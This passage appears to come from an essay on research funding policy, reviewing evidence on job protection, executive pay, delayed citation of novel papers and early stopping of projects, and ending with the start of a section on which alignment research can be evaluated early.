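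The result is only partly relevant to failure tolerance. Acharya and colleagues mention that such laws may stop employers from punishing short-run failures, but their main explanation concerns employees who succeed. An employer may threaten to dismiss an inventor to keep more of the profit. Two developers who sued the video game company Activision, for example, alleged that it had fired them after they finished a game and before they received their royalties. A law against bad-faith dismissal makes this harder, so employees have more reason to put effort into a risky project. The equivalent for a scientist would be protection against losing credit for a discovery, rather than protection after a failed experiment.

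The same economists then studied the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 1970 to 2002. In *Labor Laws and Innovation* (2013), they estimate that Britain's tightening of dismissal procedures in 1987 increased patents by 1.3%, citations by 1.6% and the spread of citations by 2.2%. The wider spread suggests slightly more risk-taking. Laws on unions and strikes had no consistent positive effect. To remove the influence of other national changes, they also subtracted the patents of independent inventors, who have no employer to dismiss them, and the results held.

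Two studies of wider groups of countries reached the opposite conclusion. *Labor law and innovation revisited* (Francis, Kim and colleagues, 2018) examined 20 countries other than the United States in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that stronger job protection reduced innovation, partly because inventors shirked and partly because people did not move to the jobs where they would have been most useful. The harm was greater in companies that spent heavily on research, where Acharya and colleagues would have expected the largest benefit. *Employment protection and industry innovation* (2017) found that strict job protection lowered innovation in industries that often lay people off.

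The kind of job protection may explain some of the disagreement. A rule against bad-faith dismissal still allows an employer to close a failed project and let its staff go. Broader rules make every dismissal expensive, which may discourage companies from starting projects they might later need to stop. In Manso's model, too, protection can help or hurt innovation, depending on whether people would otherwise play safe or shirk. But the kind of protection doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the four-country study also found benefits from general procedural hurdles to dismissal, which go well beyond a ban on bad faith.

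### Options and golden parachutes

Companies can also protect their executives by contract. A golden parachute is a large payment to an executive who loses the job, usually after a takeover. In *Incentives and innovation*, Francis, Hasan and Sharma (2011) found that among companies in the main American share indices, golden parachutes and stock options for chief executives were both associated with more patents and citations. They found no relationship between the overall sensitivity of pay to performance and either measure.

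An option gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price is $50 and the shares rise to $80, the option is worth $30. If the shares end below $50, the option is worth nothing, however far they fall. Options therefore reward late success and limit the punishment for failure, much like the contract in Manso's model. Holders of ordinary shares lose more the further the price falls, which may be why Tian and Wang found less innovation in start-ups where insiders owned more of the company, although they did not claim that the ownership caused it.

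A later study, *Motivating high‐impact innovation* (Francis, Hasan and colleagues, 2019), linked golden parachutes and options, especially options that executives could not yet use, to patents that were influential and explored new fields. To test whether options caused the difference, Francis and colleagues used an accounting rule that made companies record options as an expense. They report that option pay and exploratory innovation both fell after the rule.

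This supports a causal effect of long-term rewards, but it does not test golden parachutes. A board planning a risky strategy may offer one to attract a chief executive willing to carry it out, and the strategy would then explain both the parachute and the patents. Chief executives also rarely do the research themselves. Heads of research are closer to it, and Lerner and Wulf (2007), as described in Acharya and colleagues' survey of earlier work, found that long-term incentives for them were associated with more innovation at listed American companies. This is also evidence about rewarding late success, which a funder can do without forgiving early failure.

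### Patents, profits and scientific breakthroughs

Patents are a useful measure because companies everywhere file them, and later citations help separate important inventions from minor ones. But Acharya and Subramanian acknowledge that patents record only successful inventions, and miss those that don't qualify or that companies keep secret. Patent counts therefore can't show whether protected companies also failed more often, which Azoulay and colleagues examined at HHMI by counting flops. Patents also leave out most theoretical work, since nobody can patent a law of nature or a mathematical theorem.

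Profits are a worse substitute. A company profits from a discovery only as far as it can charge for its use, while much of the value of a scientific breakthrough goes to people who pay nothing for it. Gene targeting was valuable mainly because thousands of other laboratories could use it. Even among public companies, Tian and Wang found that tolerance for failure raised a company's value only in industries where innovation was important. The failed start-ups in Zhang's study lost money for their investors but still produced knowledge that the parent companies used.

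In both the good-faith and bankruptcy studies, most of the gain was in the number of patents, and their average influence changed little. In the good-faith study, patents rose by 12.2% and citations by 18.8%, so citations per patent rose by only about 6% (1.188 / 1.122). The bankruptcy estimates imply a rise of about 4%. At HHMI, by the preferred estimate, the typical paper became about 42% more likely to reach the top 1%. These measures are not directly comparable, because a few exceptional patents could appear without moving the average much. But the difference matters to a funder looking for rare breakthroughs, since a country or company could produce 10% more patents of the usual quality and no additional breakthroughs.

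## How badly do short evaluation windows misjudge novel research?

Two years after publication, highly novel papers are about a quarter less likely than comparable conventional ones to be among the most cited in their field. By the fourth year they are more likely to be, and after fifteen years they are more than 50% more likely. A funder that relies on early citation counts will therefore undervalue novel work, though reviewers can also consider things other than citations. Some results are not widely used or cited until decades after publication, a pattern called delayed recognition, but such cases are rare.

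### How novel papers fare over fifteen years

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied 661,643 research articles from 2001, covering all fields. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair counts for more if the journals are far apart:

novelty = sum of (1 − similarity) over all new pairs

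Similarity runs from 0 to 1. It is high when papers tend to cite both journals alongside the same other journals.

In one of their examples, Peter Klein, then an HHMI investigator, and his colleagues showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps switch genes off. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, nine of them new. One new pair was *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, which had a similarity of 0.12, so the pair added 0.88 to the paper's novelty score. The total of 6.89 put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty. It later reached the top 1% for citations too, partly because it suggested a new way to treat cancer.

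About 89% of the papers contained no new pair. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each field highly novel and the remaining papers with new pairs moderately novel. The table compares each group's odds of being among the 1% most cited papers in the field with those of papers with no new pair, adjusted for field and the numbers of authors and references. Year 1 is the calendar year of publication.

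| Citations counted through | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| Year 2 | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| Year 3 | 3% lower (not significant) | 10% lower |
| Year 4 | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| Year 5 | 17% higher | 4% lower (not significant) |
| Year 10 | 43% higher | 9% higher |
| Year 15 | 57% higher | 13% higher |

Hits are papers in the top 1%, which are rare enough that their odds and probabilities are almost the same. A highly novel paper is 0.75 times as likely as a conventional one to be a hit after two years and 1.57 times as likely after fifteen. A funder that used two-year counts to predict long-run hits would therefore underestimate the hit rate of highly novel papers relative to conventional ones by about half (0.75 / 1.57 = 0.48).

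Early citation counts are a biased guide to novel work as a group, but most novel papers with few early citations never become hits, so a pessimistic forecast about any one of them will usually be right. If a conventional paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1% in fifteen years, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance. Highly novel papers are also more likely to end up among the least cited 10%.

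Part of the delay could come from where novel papers are published. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower. The impact factor is the average number of citations to a journal's articles from the previous two years, so an editor who wants to raise it has a reason to reject novel work. But the delay also appeared among papers in the leading journals.

Longer evaluation windows do not fully solve the problem, because the extra citations come from other fields. After fifteen years, highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no measurable advantage within their own field. A panel drawn entirely from the applicant's discipline might undervalue such work even if it met many years later.

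The measure detects only new pairs of journals in a paper's references, so a mathematician who proves a surprising theorem with familiar tools could score zero. Newer measures detect new words and phrases in the text, and Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) report in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that these identify Nobel Prize-winning papers better than reference-based measures do. Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper used it within three years, which could exclude ideas that took longer to catch on, but they report that dropping this rule did not change the results.

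A funder also has to allow for the time it takes to produce a paper. If the first paper from a grant appears after two years, reviewers in year three have one year of citations to judge it by, and reviewers in year five have three. Three years after publication, highly novel papers have only just caught up. This is consistent with the four to five years it took HHMI investigators to pull ahead.

### Papers that wait for decades

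Some papers go almost unnoticed for much longer and then become popular. Researchers call them sleeping beauties. Earlier studies identified them by choosing a minimum length of sleep and a minimum number of later citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced these cut-offs with an index they call the beauty coefficient. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and add up how far the paper fell below the line each year until the peak:

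*B* = sum of (*line* − *actual*) / max(1, *actual*)

Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then peaks at 20 in the eleventh. The line rises by two a year, so the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and *B* is 90. If the paper had received five citations in each of those ten years, *B* would be 13.5. *B* is zero for a paper whose citations rise steadily or peak in the year it appears.

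Ke and colleagues calculated the index for 22 million papers in the sciences and social sciences. Most scores were low, but the delays formed a continuous range, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. They conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

One of the fifteen highest scores belongs to a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Ke and colleagues date its awakening to 1994, 59 years later. Experts had noticed it long before then. Niels Bohr published a reply within months, and physicists and philosophers kept debating it. Citations rose sharply once researchers began using entanglement, the effect at the centre of the argument, for computing and cryptography.

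For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Often a paper became important because of something that happened outside its field, and a funder could not have learned its value by delaying the review a few more years.

### Are long delays common or rare?

Other studies have found few long delays in recognition. *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) examined 450,000 papers from 1980 and found only 60, or 1.3 in 10,000, that were rarely cited for five years and then highly cited over the next fifteen. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* (Bornmann, Ye and Ye, 2018) compared each paper's citations with the average for its field. Among 5.4 million papers, it found 315 with delayed recognition and 2,130 with the opposite pattern, an early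 burst of citations followed by decline.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different kinds of papers. The top 1% of papers in the study by Ke and colleagues have a *B* of about 33 or more. A paper with no citations for ten years and then a peak of eight in one year scores 36, so the top 1% includes many papers that were cited late but were never very influential. Glänzel and Garfield counted only late-cited papers that became highly cited.

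The share of important papers that were recognised late is more useful to a funder. If the important papers are the most cited 1% of the 450,000, there are 4,500 of them, and 60 late ones would be 1.3%. *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher share in a set of 733,648 physics records, where a third of highly cited papers had a significant delay.

Tao and colleagues probably overstate the problem, because they measured delay with the beauty coefficient. For a paper with no early citations, the coefficient is proportional to the height of the citation peak. After ten years without citations, a peak of 100 gives a coefficient of 450 and a peak of five gives 22.5, although the delay is the same. Highly cited papers can therefore look more delayed just because they are highly cited. The poster also concludes that most high-impact research faces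 delayed recognition, but its own figure is only a third.

How long it is reasonable to wait depends on the field. Bornmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that three years of citations are enough to judge biomedical papers, while mathematics and the humanities need seven. A funder of theoretical work that copied NIH's review schedule would judge that work too early even by this ordinary standard.

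### What early signals can predict

For research as a whole, early signals predict long-term citations fairly well. *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2025) examined 293,538 publications by researchers in Italy. Early citations and the number of people who had saved a paper in Mendeley, a program for organising references, both helped to predict citations eleven years after publication. The forecast improves the longer a funder waits.

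Before anyone has cited a paper, a model can partly predict how many citations it will get. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, trained a model to predict citations from only the title, abstract and publication date. For papers from 2021, the rank correlation between its predictions and citations after five years was 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance. The model presumably learned which topics attract citations, and that would help less with a paper that starts a new topic.

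A method can predict well on average and still be biased against novel work. Highly novel papers are only 1% of the total, so misjudging all of them would hardly affect a correlation across all papers.

Funders often judge researchers instead of single papers. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, compared the records of about 4,400 researchers in two consecutive five-year periods. "Heavy-tailed" means a few results account for a large share of the total impact. Researchers who ranked highly in the first period tended to do so in the second, especially in number of papers published, but their exceptional papers were only weakly predictable.

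Sorzano and Pueche-Granados looked for the funding policy with the highest average performance, and the best lottery they found supported five of the 4,400 researchers. This is largely because they multiplied each researcher's later score by that researcher's share of the budget, which assumes that returns do not diminish as a laboratory's funding grows. They instead propose a less concentrated lottery that favours people with strong records but leaves others a chance.

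The study also could not detect late recognition, because it counted citations only within the five-year period in which a paper appeared. If researchers publish at an even rate, their papers have on average two and a half years to collect citations. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were still behind or only just level at about that point. A researcher whose best work was slow to catch on would look mediocre in both periods, which would count as a successful prediction.

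### How much should an early null result count?

How far a funder should lower its opinion of a research agenda that has produced nothing visible depends on how often good agendas look like that. Suppose 10% of agendas are valuable. Within two years, 30% of the valuable ones and 5% of the worthless ones show a visible result. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agenda without a result is valuable is

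(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.070 / 0.925 ≈ 7.6%

Two years without a result lower the chance that an agenda is valuable only from 10% to 7.6%. If 80% of valuable agendas showed a result in that time, two years without one would lower it to about 2.3%. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 agendas.

| | 30% of valuable agendas show a result | 80% of valuable agendas show a result |
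|---|---|---|
| Valuable, with a result | 30 | 80 |
| Worthless, with a result | 45 | 45 |
| Valuable, no result | 70 | 20 |
| Worthless, no result | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of being valuable, given a result | 40% | 64% |
| Chance of being valuable, given no result | 7.6% | 2.3% |

A funder that stopped every agenda without a result would lose 70 of the 100 valuable ones in the first case and 20 in the second.

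Here the funder learns much more from seeing results at a review than from seeing none, because worthless agendas rarely produce any. If they produced presentable results as often as valuable agendas do, the funder would learn nothing from the review.

Whether to continue also depends on costs. Suppose an agenda takes six years at $500,000 a year, and a valuable one is worth $30 million if completed and nothing otherwise. At the outset, a 10% chance of $30 million is worth $3 million, exactly what the agenda costs. After two years without a result, $2 million of the cost remains. The funder should continue if the chance is now 7.6%, which is worth about $2.3 million, but stop if it is 2.3%, which is worth about $0.7 million.

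A later review helps only if valuable agendas become easier to recognise in the meantime. Suppose 10% of agendas are valuable, and 30% of those show a result by year two and 80% by year six, while the share of worthless agendas showing one stays at 5%. An agenda with no result after six years then has a 2.3% chance of being valuable. But if each later two-year period is only as informative as the first, the chance is still 4.3%, and the funder has paid for four more years to learn very little.

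The percentages are invented, and the citation evidence doesn't provide real ones for whole agendas. If Glänzel and Garfield are right that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years, that suggests something like the 80% case, at least for work that has already produced a paper. Exploratory alignment research may be closer to the 30% case because its early signals of success are weak.

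### Can reviewers see what citations miss?

A short citation window matters to a funder only if reviewers depend on citations. A mathematician can read a new proof and see that it is important before anyone has cited it. The HHMI panels of the 1990s could likewise read five papers and question the investigator.

Franzoni and Veugelers report that the average panel member for the European Research Council's early-career grants looks at more than 100 proposals in each round. They argue that such workloads push reviewers towards quick checks of citation records. These checks hurt young applicants most, because their best papers may be only a year or two old.

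But citation delays cannot explain all of the bias against novel work. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of the same council in which applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to win grants, even among the most cited researchers. Panels that ignored citations might still prefer conventional applicants.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, asks reviewers to score proposals separately before a panel meets. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel discussion, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same score, when the average success rate was 21.4%. So at least some of the disadvantage for novel proposals arose after experts had given both kinds similar scores. Similar average scores do not show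 that the reviewers could tell which novel proposals would succeed.

A single score can also hide differences that a reviewer has noticed. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100 and another is certain to produce something worth 5. Both have an expected value of 5, so a reviewer may give them the same score. A funder looking for breakthroughs could distinguish them by asking reviewers to rate the size of the possible success and its probability separately.

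Experts sometimes miss the promise of novel research. Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to turn synthetic messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, into a usable medicine. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) recounts that she applied for more than 20 grants, was repeatedly refused, and lost her faculty position. In 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman published a way to stop the molecule from provoking the immune system. The paper took until 2015 to reach 500 citations. The method later became a basis for the main mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, and Karikó and Weissman shared a Nobel Prize in 2023.

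In 2007, two years after the discovery, NIH reviewers placed one of Karikó's applications in the lower half. Two of the three called the work novel, but the reviewers wanted more preliminary data and doubted that some of the experiments would succeed. The earlier refusals are easier to defend, since Karikó had not yet solved the immune response problem, as Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge. Weissman funded some of the early work from an NIH grant he held for a different subject, much as Capecchi had used his grant for gene targeting.

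### The late successes people remember

People remember Karikó, like Capecchi, because the work succeeded, and they forget the agendas that stayed worthless. Among agendas without a result, there are about twelve worthless ones for every valuable one in the first case of the Bayesian example (855 / 70), and about 43 in the second.

Citation records, which include papers that never caught on, suggest that late recognition is rare. *On the citation lifecycle of papers with delayed recognition* examined articles that had no citations for their first ten years. For the vast majority, citations declined immediately after the first one, which was often also the last.

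A funder could get better estimates from its own archives if it kept files on failed agendas as well as successful ones. If reviewers had recorded a probability of success at each review, the funder could check many years later how often agendas with no results to show at the time had proved valuable, and whether reviewers had been able to identify them.

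## When does stopping projects early yield more breakthroughs?

Stopping projects early yields more breakthroughs when a cheap first stage shows which projects are promising and most of the cost comes later. A funder can then try many radical ideas and fully fund only a few. Long commitments work better when early results are slow or misleading, when most of the money is spent before there are any results, or when the threat of termination leads researchers to propose safer work. The argument for early stopping rests mainly on theoretical models, with some support from studies of companies and venture capital.

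### What the freedom to stop is worth

*Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) models funding in two stages. The funder first pays for a test, such as building a prototype, which brings good or bad news. It then decides whether to pay for the rest of the project. After bad news, the project would cost more to complete than it is worth on average, so a funder that is free to stop will stop. A committed funder pays anyway, because the damage to its reputation from stopping would outweigh the money saved.

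Two invented projects show the difference. Each costs 1 to test and 5 to complete.

| | Radical project | Modest project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of good news | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of success after good news | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success after bad news | 2% | 20% |
| Payoff from success | 40 | 20 |
| Value to a funder that can stop | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Value to a committed funder | −3.28 | +1.6 |

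After good news, the radical project has an expected payoff of 20 (half of 40), which is 15 more than it costs to complete. A funder that can stop pays for the test every time but for completion only one time in ten:

0.10 × (20 − 5) − 1 = 0.5

A committed funder always pays 6. After bad news it can expect a payoff of only 0.8 (2% of 40):

0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 0.8 − 6 = −3.28

For the modest project, the same calculations give 0.60 × (10 − 5) − 1 = 2 and 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 4 − 6 = 1.6.

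The gap between the two values is what the abandonment option is worth:

chance of bad news × (cost to complete − expected payoff after bad news)

This is 0.90 × 4.2 = 3.78 for the radical project and 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 for the modest one. A committed funder gives up this amount on every project it starts. It can afford the loss on the modest project but not on the radical one, so it funds only the modest one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that funders who adopt a policy of tolerance to promote innovation may end up funding less radical work.

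This doesn't contradict Manso, who asked how to get a researcher to explore once a funder has decided to pay, whereas Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf asked which projects the funder would agree to start.

### A radical project is not just a risky one

The outcome in the model depends on how much the test reveals. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call a project more experimental when the gap between its expected payoff after good news and after bad news is larger. The gap is 19.2 for the radical project and 6 for the modest one.

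A riskier project does not necessarily have a more valuable abandonment option. Suppose success in the modest project were worth 200 instead of 20 but was only a tenth as likely, with a 5% chance after good news and a 2% chance after bad news. The project would be far riskier, but its expected payoffs would still be 10 and 4, and the abandonment option would still be worth only 0.4.

Now suppose the modest project had a more revealing test, with expected payoffs of 12 after good news and 1 after bad news. The average payoff would still be 7.6, so the project would still be worth 1.6 to a committed funder. But its value to a funder that could stop after bad news would rise from 2 to 3.2.

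A low chance of success is therefore not always a reason to stop a project early. If a funder thinks an attempt to prove a hard theorem is worth its full cost, and a year's work would reveal little about whether anyone will prove it, the funder loses little by promising to pay for the whole attempt.

The freedom to stop also makes it worth paying for better tests. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. Funding it outright would lose $1 million on average. But suppose a test had a one-in-ten chance of showing that the chance of success is 10%, and would otherwise show that it is zero. After a good result, the investment would be worth $89 million on average ($100 million minus the $11 million), so an investor who was free to stop after a bad one could pay up to $8.9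 million for the test. An investor who had already promised the $11 million would gain nothing from it.

### When most of the money goes first

The value of being able to stop early depends on the order of the costs as well as their total. If the radical project cost 5 to test and 1 to complete, the abandonment option would be worth only 0.18 (0.90 × 0.2), because the funder would have spent most of the money before learning the test result. Neither kind of funder would then start the project. A study that needs an expensive new instrument before its first experiment has much the same problem.

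Cheaper tests should therefore lead funders to take more risks. Industry observers cited by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf estimate that the cost of a first experiment for an internet business fell from about $5 million to under $50,000 in a decade. In a separate study, Nanda, Rhodes-Kropf and Michael Ewens compared start-ups first funded in 2002–2005 with those first funded in 2006–2010. Investors became more willing to back young and unproven founders in industries where Amazon's cloud computing service had made it cheaper to start a company.

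The drawback is that funding tends to go to whatever is cheap to test, regardless of importance. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest this is one reason mobile apps attracted plentiful capital while biotechnology and clean energy did not. A research funder that stopped most projects after a year might similarly come to favour subjects in which a year is enough to learn something.

### Researchers who would rather not be stopped

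So far the example includes only the funder's money. In the full model, early termination also harms the person doing the work, who must be compensated for the risk. If the harm is *h* and the funder can stop projects early, the radical project is worth 0.5 − 0.9*h* in total and the modest one 2 − 0.4*h*. The values with a committed funder don't change.

If *h* is 2, the modest project does better with a committed funder (1.6 against 1.2), and nobody can start the radical one. The harm matters more for the radical project because it is so likely to be terminated. With these figures, the radical project can start only if *h* is below about 0.56, so a funder with a strict review also needs researchers who don't much mind failing it.

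If funders could set a separate policy for each project, they would commit to some projects and stay free to stop others. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that they often can't, because a funder's reputation or rules apply to everyone it funds. HHMI, for example, offers its two-year phase-out to any investigator who fails a review.

A general policy of tolerating failure affects whom the funder picks. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare two doctoral programmes. Chicago, by reputation, drops a large part of each class after the general exams, while MIT graduates most of the students it admits. They argue that Chicago should therefore be more willing to admit unconventional applicants, though they offer no admissions data. HHMI, a tolerant funder, fits the pattern, since its judges looked for people who already had an important paper and NIH grants. But any funder with far more good candidates than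 places would probably do the same.

Competition among funders can make matters worse. If most researchers strongly dislike termination, funders may all promise tolerance to attract them, leaving nobody to fund the most experimental projects, even for the few researchers who would accept the risk of being stopped. Leading a stopped project may also become more shameful as funders stop fewer of them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think this could explain why Europe and Japan produce few radical start-ups. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, Skype's European founders got their early money from American investors.

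Unlike other funders in the model, governments and universities can tolerate failure and still fund radical work, because they don't need their projects to earn a return. But their budgets are limited. The table shows what each policy would achieve on average with a budget of 60 units for projects like the two above.

| | Projects started | Successes | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical projects, free to stop | 40 | 2.0 | 80 |
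| Radical projects, committed | 10 | 0.7 | 27 |
| Modest projects, free to stop | 15 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Modest projects, committed | 10 | 3.8 | 76 |

Being free to stop projects early roughly triples the number of radical successes. The modest projects still have a higher total payoff, so a funder that wants breakthroughs has to accept a somewhat lower return.

### Starting many projects and stopping most of them

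Vilkkumaa, Salo and colleagues (2015), in *Fostering breakthrough technologies*, looked for the best funding policy under two goals. To get the highest total value, a funder should give long-term grants to a fairly small group of projects that initially look best. To get the most exceptional projects, it should start a large number, review them while they are under way and abandon a high proportion.

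The reason for the second result has to do with how a careful funder treats an uncertain estimate. Vilkkumaa (2014), in *Lectio Praecursoria*, a talk introducing her doctoral thesis, explains that the funder should move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and move it further the less reliable it is. In the standard version of this correction,

corrected value = average + *w* × (estimate − average)

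where *w* is the variance of true project values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Suppose projects are worth 10 on average with a variance of 4, and reviewers estimate that one is worth 20. If the error variance is also 4, the corrected value is 15. If it is 36, the corrected value is 11, barely above average.

The correction is sensible, but it makes all highly uncertain projects look mediocre, including the few that will prove extraordinary. Vilkkumaa gives Capecchi's gene targeting as an example. Funding such projects for a trial period lets the funder get a better estimate before deciding whether to commit the larger sum.

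Parkkali (2024), in *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, a master's thesis that extends the model, sets out the budget. Suppose a funder starts *L* projects each year, reviews them after *q* years and stops *A* of them, and the rest run for *d* years in all. Once the programme is fully under way, its yearly cost is

*qL* + (*d* − *q*)(*L* − *A*) + the cost of the reviews

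where the unit is one project funded for one year. A funder that can afford 60 such units a year, with projects lasting six years, could start ten a year and complete them all. Or it could start 35, stop 30 of them after the first year and complete five (35 + 5 × 5 = 60). This leaves out the reviews. If each review cost a fifth of a unit, the funder could start only 29.

The second policy completes half as many projects. Parkkali attributes the lower total value of such policies partly to the cost of reviews and partly to money spent on abandoned projects. But in the two examples above, stopping raised the total payoff because neither project was worth completing after bad news. Many ordinary research projects are worth completing even with no chance of a breakthrough, because others can build on their results.

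Parkkali also cites two empirical studies. A study of 1,500 German companies found that starting a broad range of projects was most useful under uncertainty and when the company could abandon some of them. A study of ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research, found that the power to stop, shrink or extend projects was especially valuable when they were going badly. Both studies support active management of projects, but neither compares early stopping with a long commitment to similar people.

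### How accurate do the evaluations have to be?

Suppose the same funder receives 100 proposals a year, five of which would lead to breakthroughs if completed. It can give six-year grants to the ten its panel ranks highest, or start the top 35 and complete five. The table shows how many breakthroughs each policy would produce per year. The last two columns differ in how many potential breakthroughs survive the review after the first year.

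| What the panel can tell from the proposals | Six-year grants to the top 10 | Start 35, review keeps half the breakthroughs | Start 35, review keeps 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (top 10 contain 0.5 breakthroughs, top 35 contain 1.75) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Something (1.5 and 3.25) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| A great deal (4 and 5) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Early stopping helps most in the top right corner, where the panel can tell nothing from the proposals but the review is accurate. It triples the number of breakthroughs there. If the panel can recognise most of the breakthroughs from the proposals, early stopping adds little even with a very good review, and with a mediocre one it leads to fewer breakthroughs.

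Vilkkumaa and colleagues likewise found that their two goals conflict most when first evaluations are very uncertain but soon become more accurate. In the top right corner, the funder gains about 1.1 breakthroughs and loses five completed projects, which is worthwhile if a breakthrough is worth at least six ordinary projects.

Venture capital seems close to the top row. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that at one large and successful firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups had a correlation of only 0.1 with the start-ups' eventual performance. The partners were scoring companies they had already chosen to fund, which makes the correlation lower than it would be for all applicants. Still, if professionals rank their own choices this poorly, it makes sense to try more of them.

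An accurate review is less useful if it comes late. If the review came after two years instead of one, the funder could start only 20 projects a year and still complete five. After three years it could start 15, and after four years about 12. In the top row, even a perfect review would yield 1.0, 0.75 or about 0.6 breakthroughs, compared with 0.5 from six-year grants. HHMI investigators took four to five years to pull ahead in publications, so a funder that judged similar work by publications would gain little from stopping it early.

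A Finnish summary of the model, in ETLA's *Universities, Funding Systems, and the Renewal of the Industrial Knowledge Base*, acknowledges that the model leaves out differences in time span between fields. The model also assumes that radical and routine innovations arise in the same way, and that the radical ones are just the most valuable. If breakthroughs usually start more slowly than routine work, a review at a fixed date will reject too many of them, and the model's advice will be too favourable to early stopping.

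The funder also needs enough money to continue the projects that pass. The radical project in the first example is worth 0.5 if every good result leads to further funding. Its value falls to zero if the funder can continue only two thirds of the promising projects, or if the review mistakenly rejects a third of them. A funder can also start too many projects, because, as ETLA warns in its summary, each additional trial grant leaves less for long-term support.

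### What researchers propose under each policy

On Nintil, José Luis Ricón objects that funders don't choose from a fixed pool of projects. Researchers devise projects based on what they expect to get funded, and for how long. Starting many projects and stopping most may be right for a given set of proposals. But if scientists propose breakthrough projects only when they are confident of having plenty of time, a funder known for stopping projects early will never see those proposals.

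Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model covers part of this, because the researcher can turn down a funder who might stop the project. But the researcher can't switch to a safer project, as Manso's theory predicts they would when safe work is the alternative.

Ricón's objection is strongest where reviews are slow or inaccurate, because early stopping has the smallest advantage there to begin with. In the top row of the table, where the review keeps 90% of the breakthroughs, the number of potential breakthroughs per 100 proposals would have to fall from five to 1.6 before six-year grants did better. If the review kept only half, a fall to 2.9 would be enough. If it kept 90% but took place after three years, a fall to 3.7 would be enough.

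Some of the missing projects would have failed the early review, so the funder loses nothing further when those researchers don't apply. It does lose when researchers who would have passed don't apply, or choose a project that is sure to look good after a year. Choosing such projects also makes the review less informative. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention earlier work suggesting that entrepreneurs misrepresent their progress to secure the next round of funding. In the radical example, if more than about 13% of the researchers with bad news made it look good, the project would no longer be worth starting.

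Generous first-round funding may also attract weaker applicants. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes a model in which researchers apply only if their chance of success justifies the effort. When evaluation becomes noisier, success depends less on merit, and more people with weak proposals apply. A funder that accepted 35 of 100 proposals after a quick look would probably receive many more than 100 the following year. If the additional applicants were mostly weak, the share of potential breakthroughs would fall even if every strong applicant still applied.

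But strictness can also improve researchers' work. In another model that Carnehl and colleagues discuss, applicants can put effort into improving their proposals, and the funder benefits from promising to reject some that it would like to fund. A demanding review after a year might similarly lead researchers to use that year better. However, the model assumes that applicants know how to improve their chances, and researchers trying a new method often don't.

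None of these models shows which response would be strongest among scientists. A funder could find out by offering both kinds of grant and comparing the applicants and proposals each attracts. The two can also coexist, as in one version of Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, where some funders commit to projects and others stay free to stop them. Researchers whose projects have a revealing early test go to the funders that are free to stop, and the others go to the committed ones. This requires enough funders of both kinds, and researchers must be able to find the right one.

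## Which alignment research can be judged early?

A funder can judge alignment research early when researchers can try a method on a current AI model and compare it with a simpler method. Such a test may take only a few weeks, and failing it is often a good reason to stop. Passing is weaker evidence, because the method may still fail on the more capable models it will eventually be used on. Some long-term goals, such as completely understanding how a model works, have no early test that everyone accepts. Research teams at two leading AI developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have moved away from that goal since 2025, and some other researchers think this is a mistake.

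### What makes a quick test possible?

A quick test needs a current model that shows the problem and a way to tell whether the method has worked. For example, a team that wants to detect harmful requests to a chatbot can label a few thousand requests and count how many its detector gets wrong. The test also needs a baseline, meaning a simpler method to compare against, because a detector that gets 95% right is not an improvement if an ordinary classifier gets 99%.

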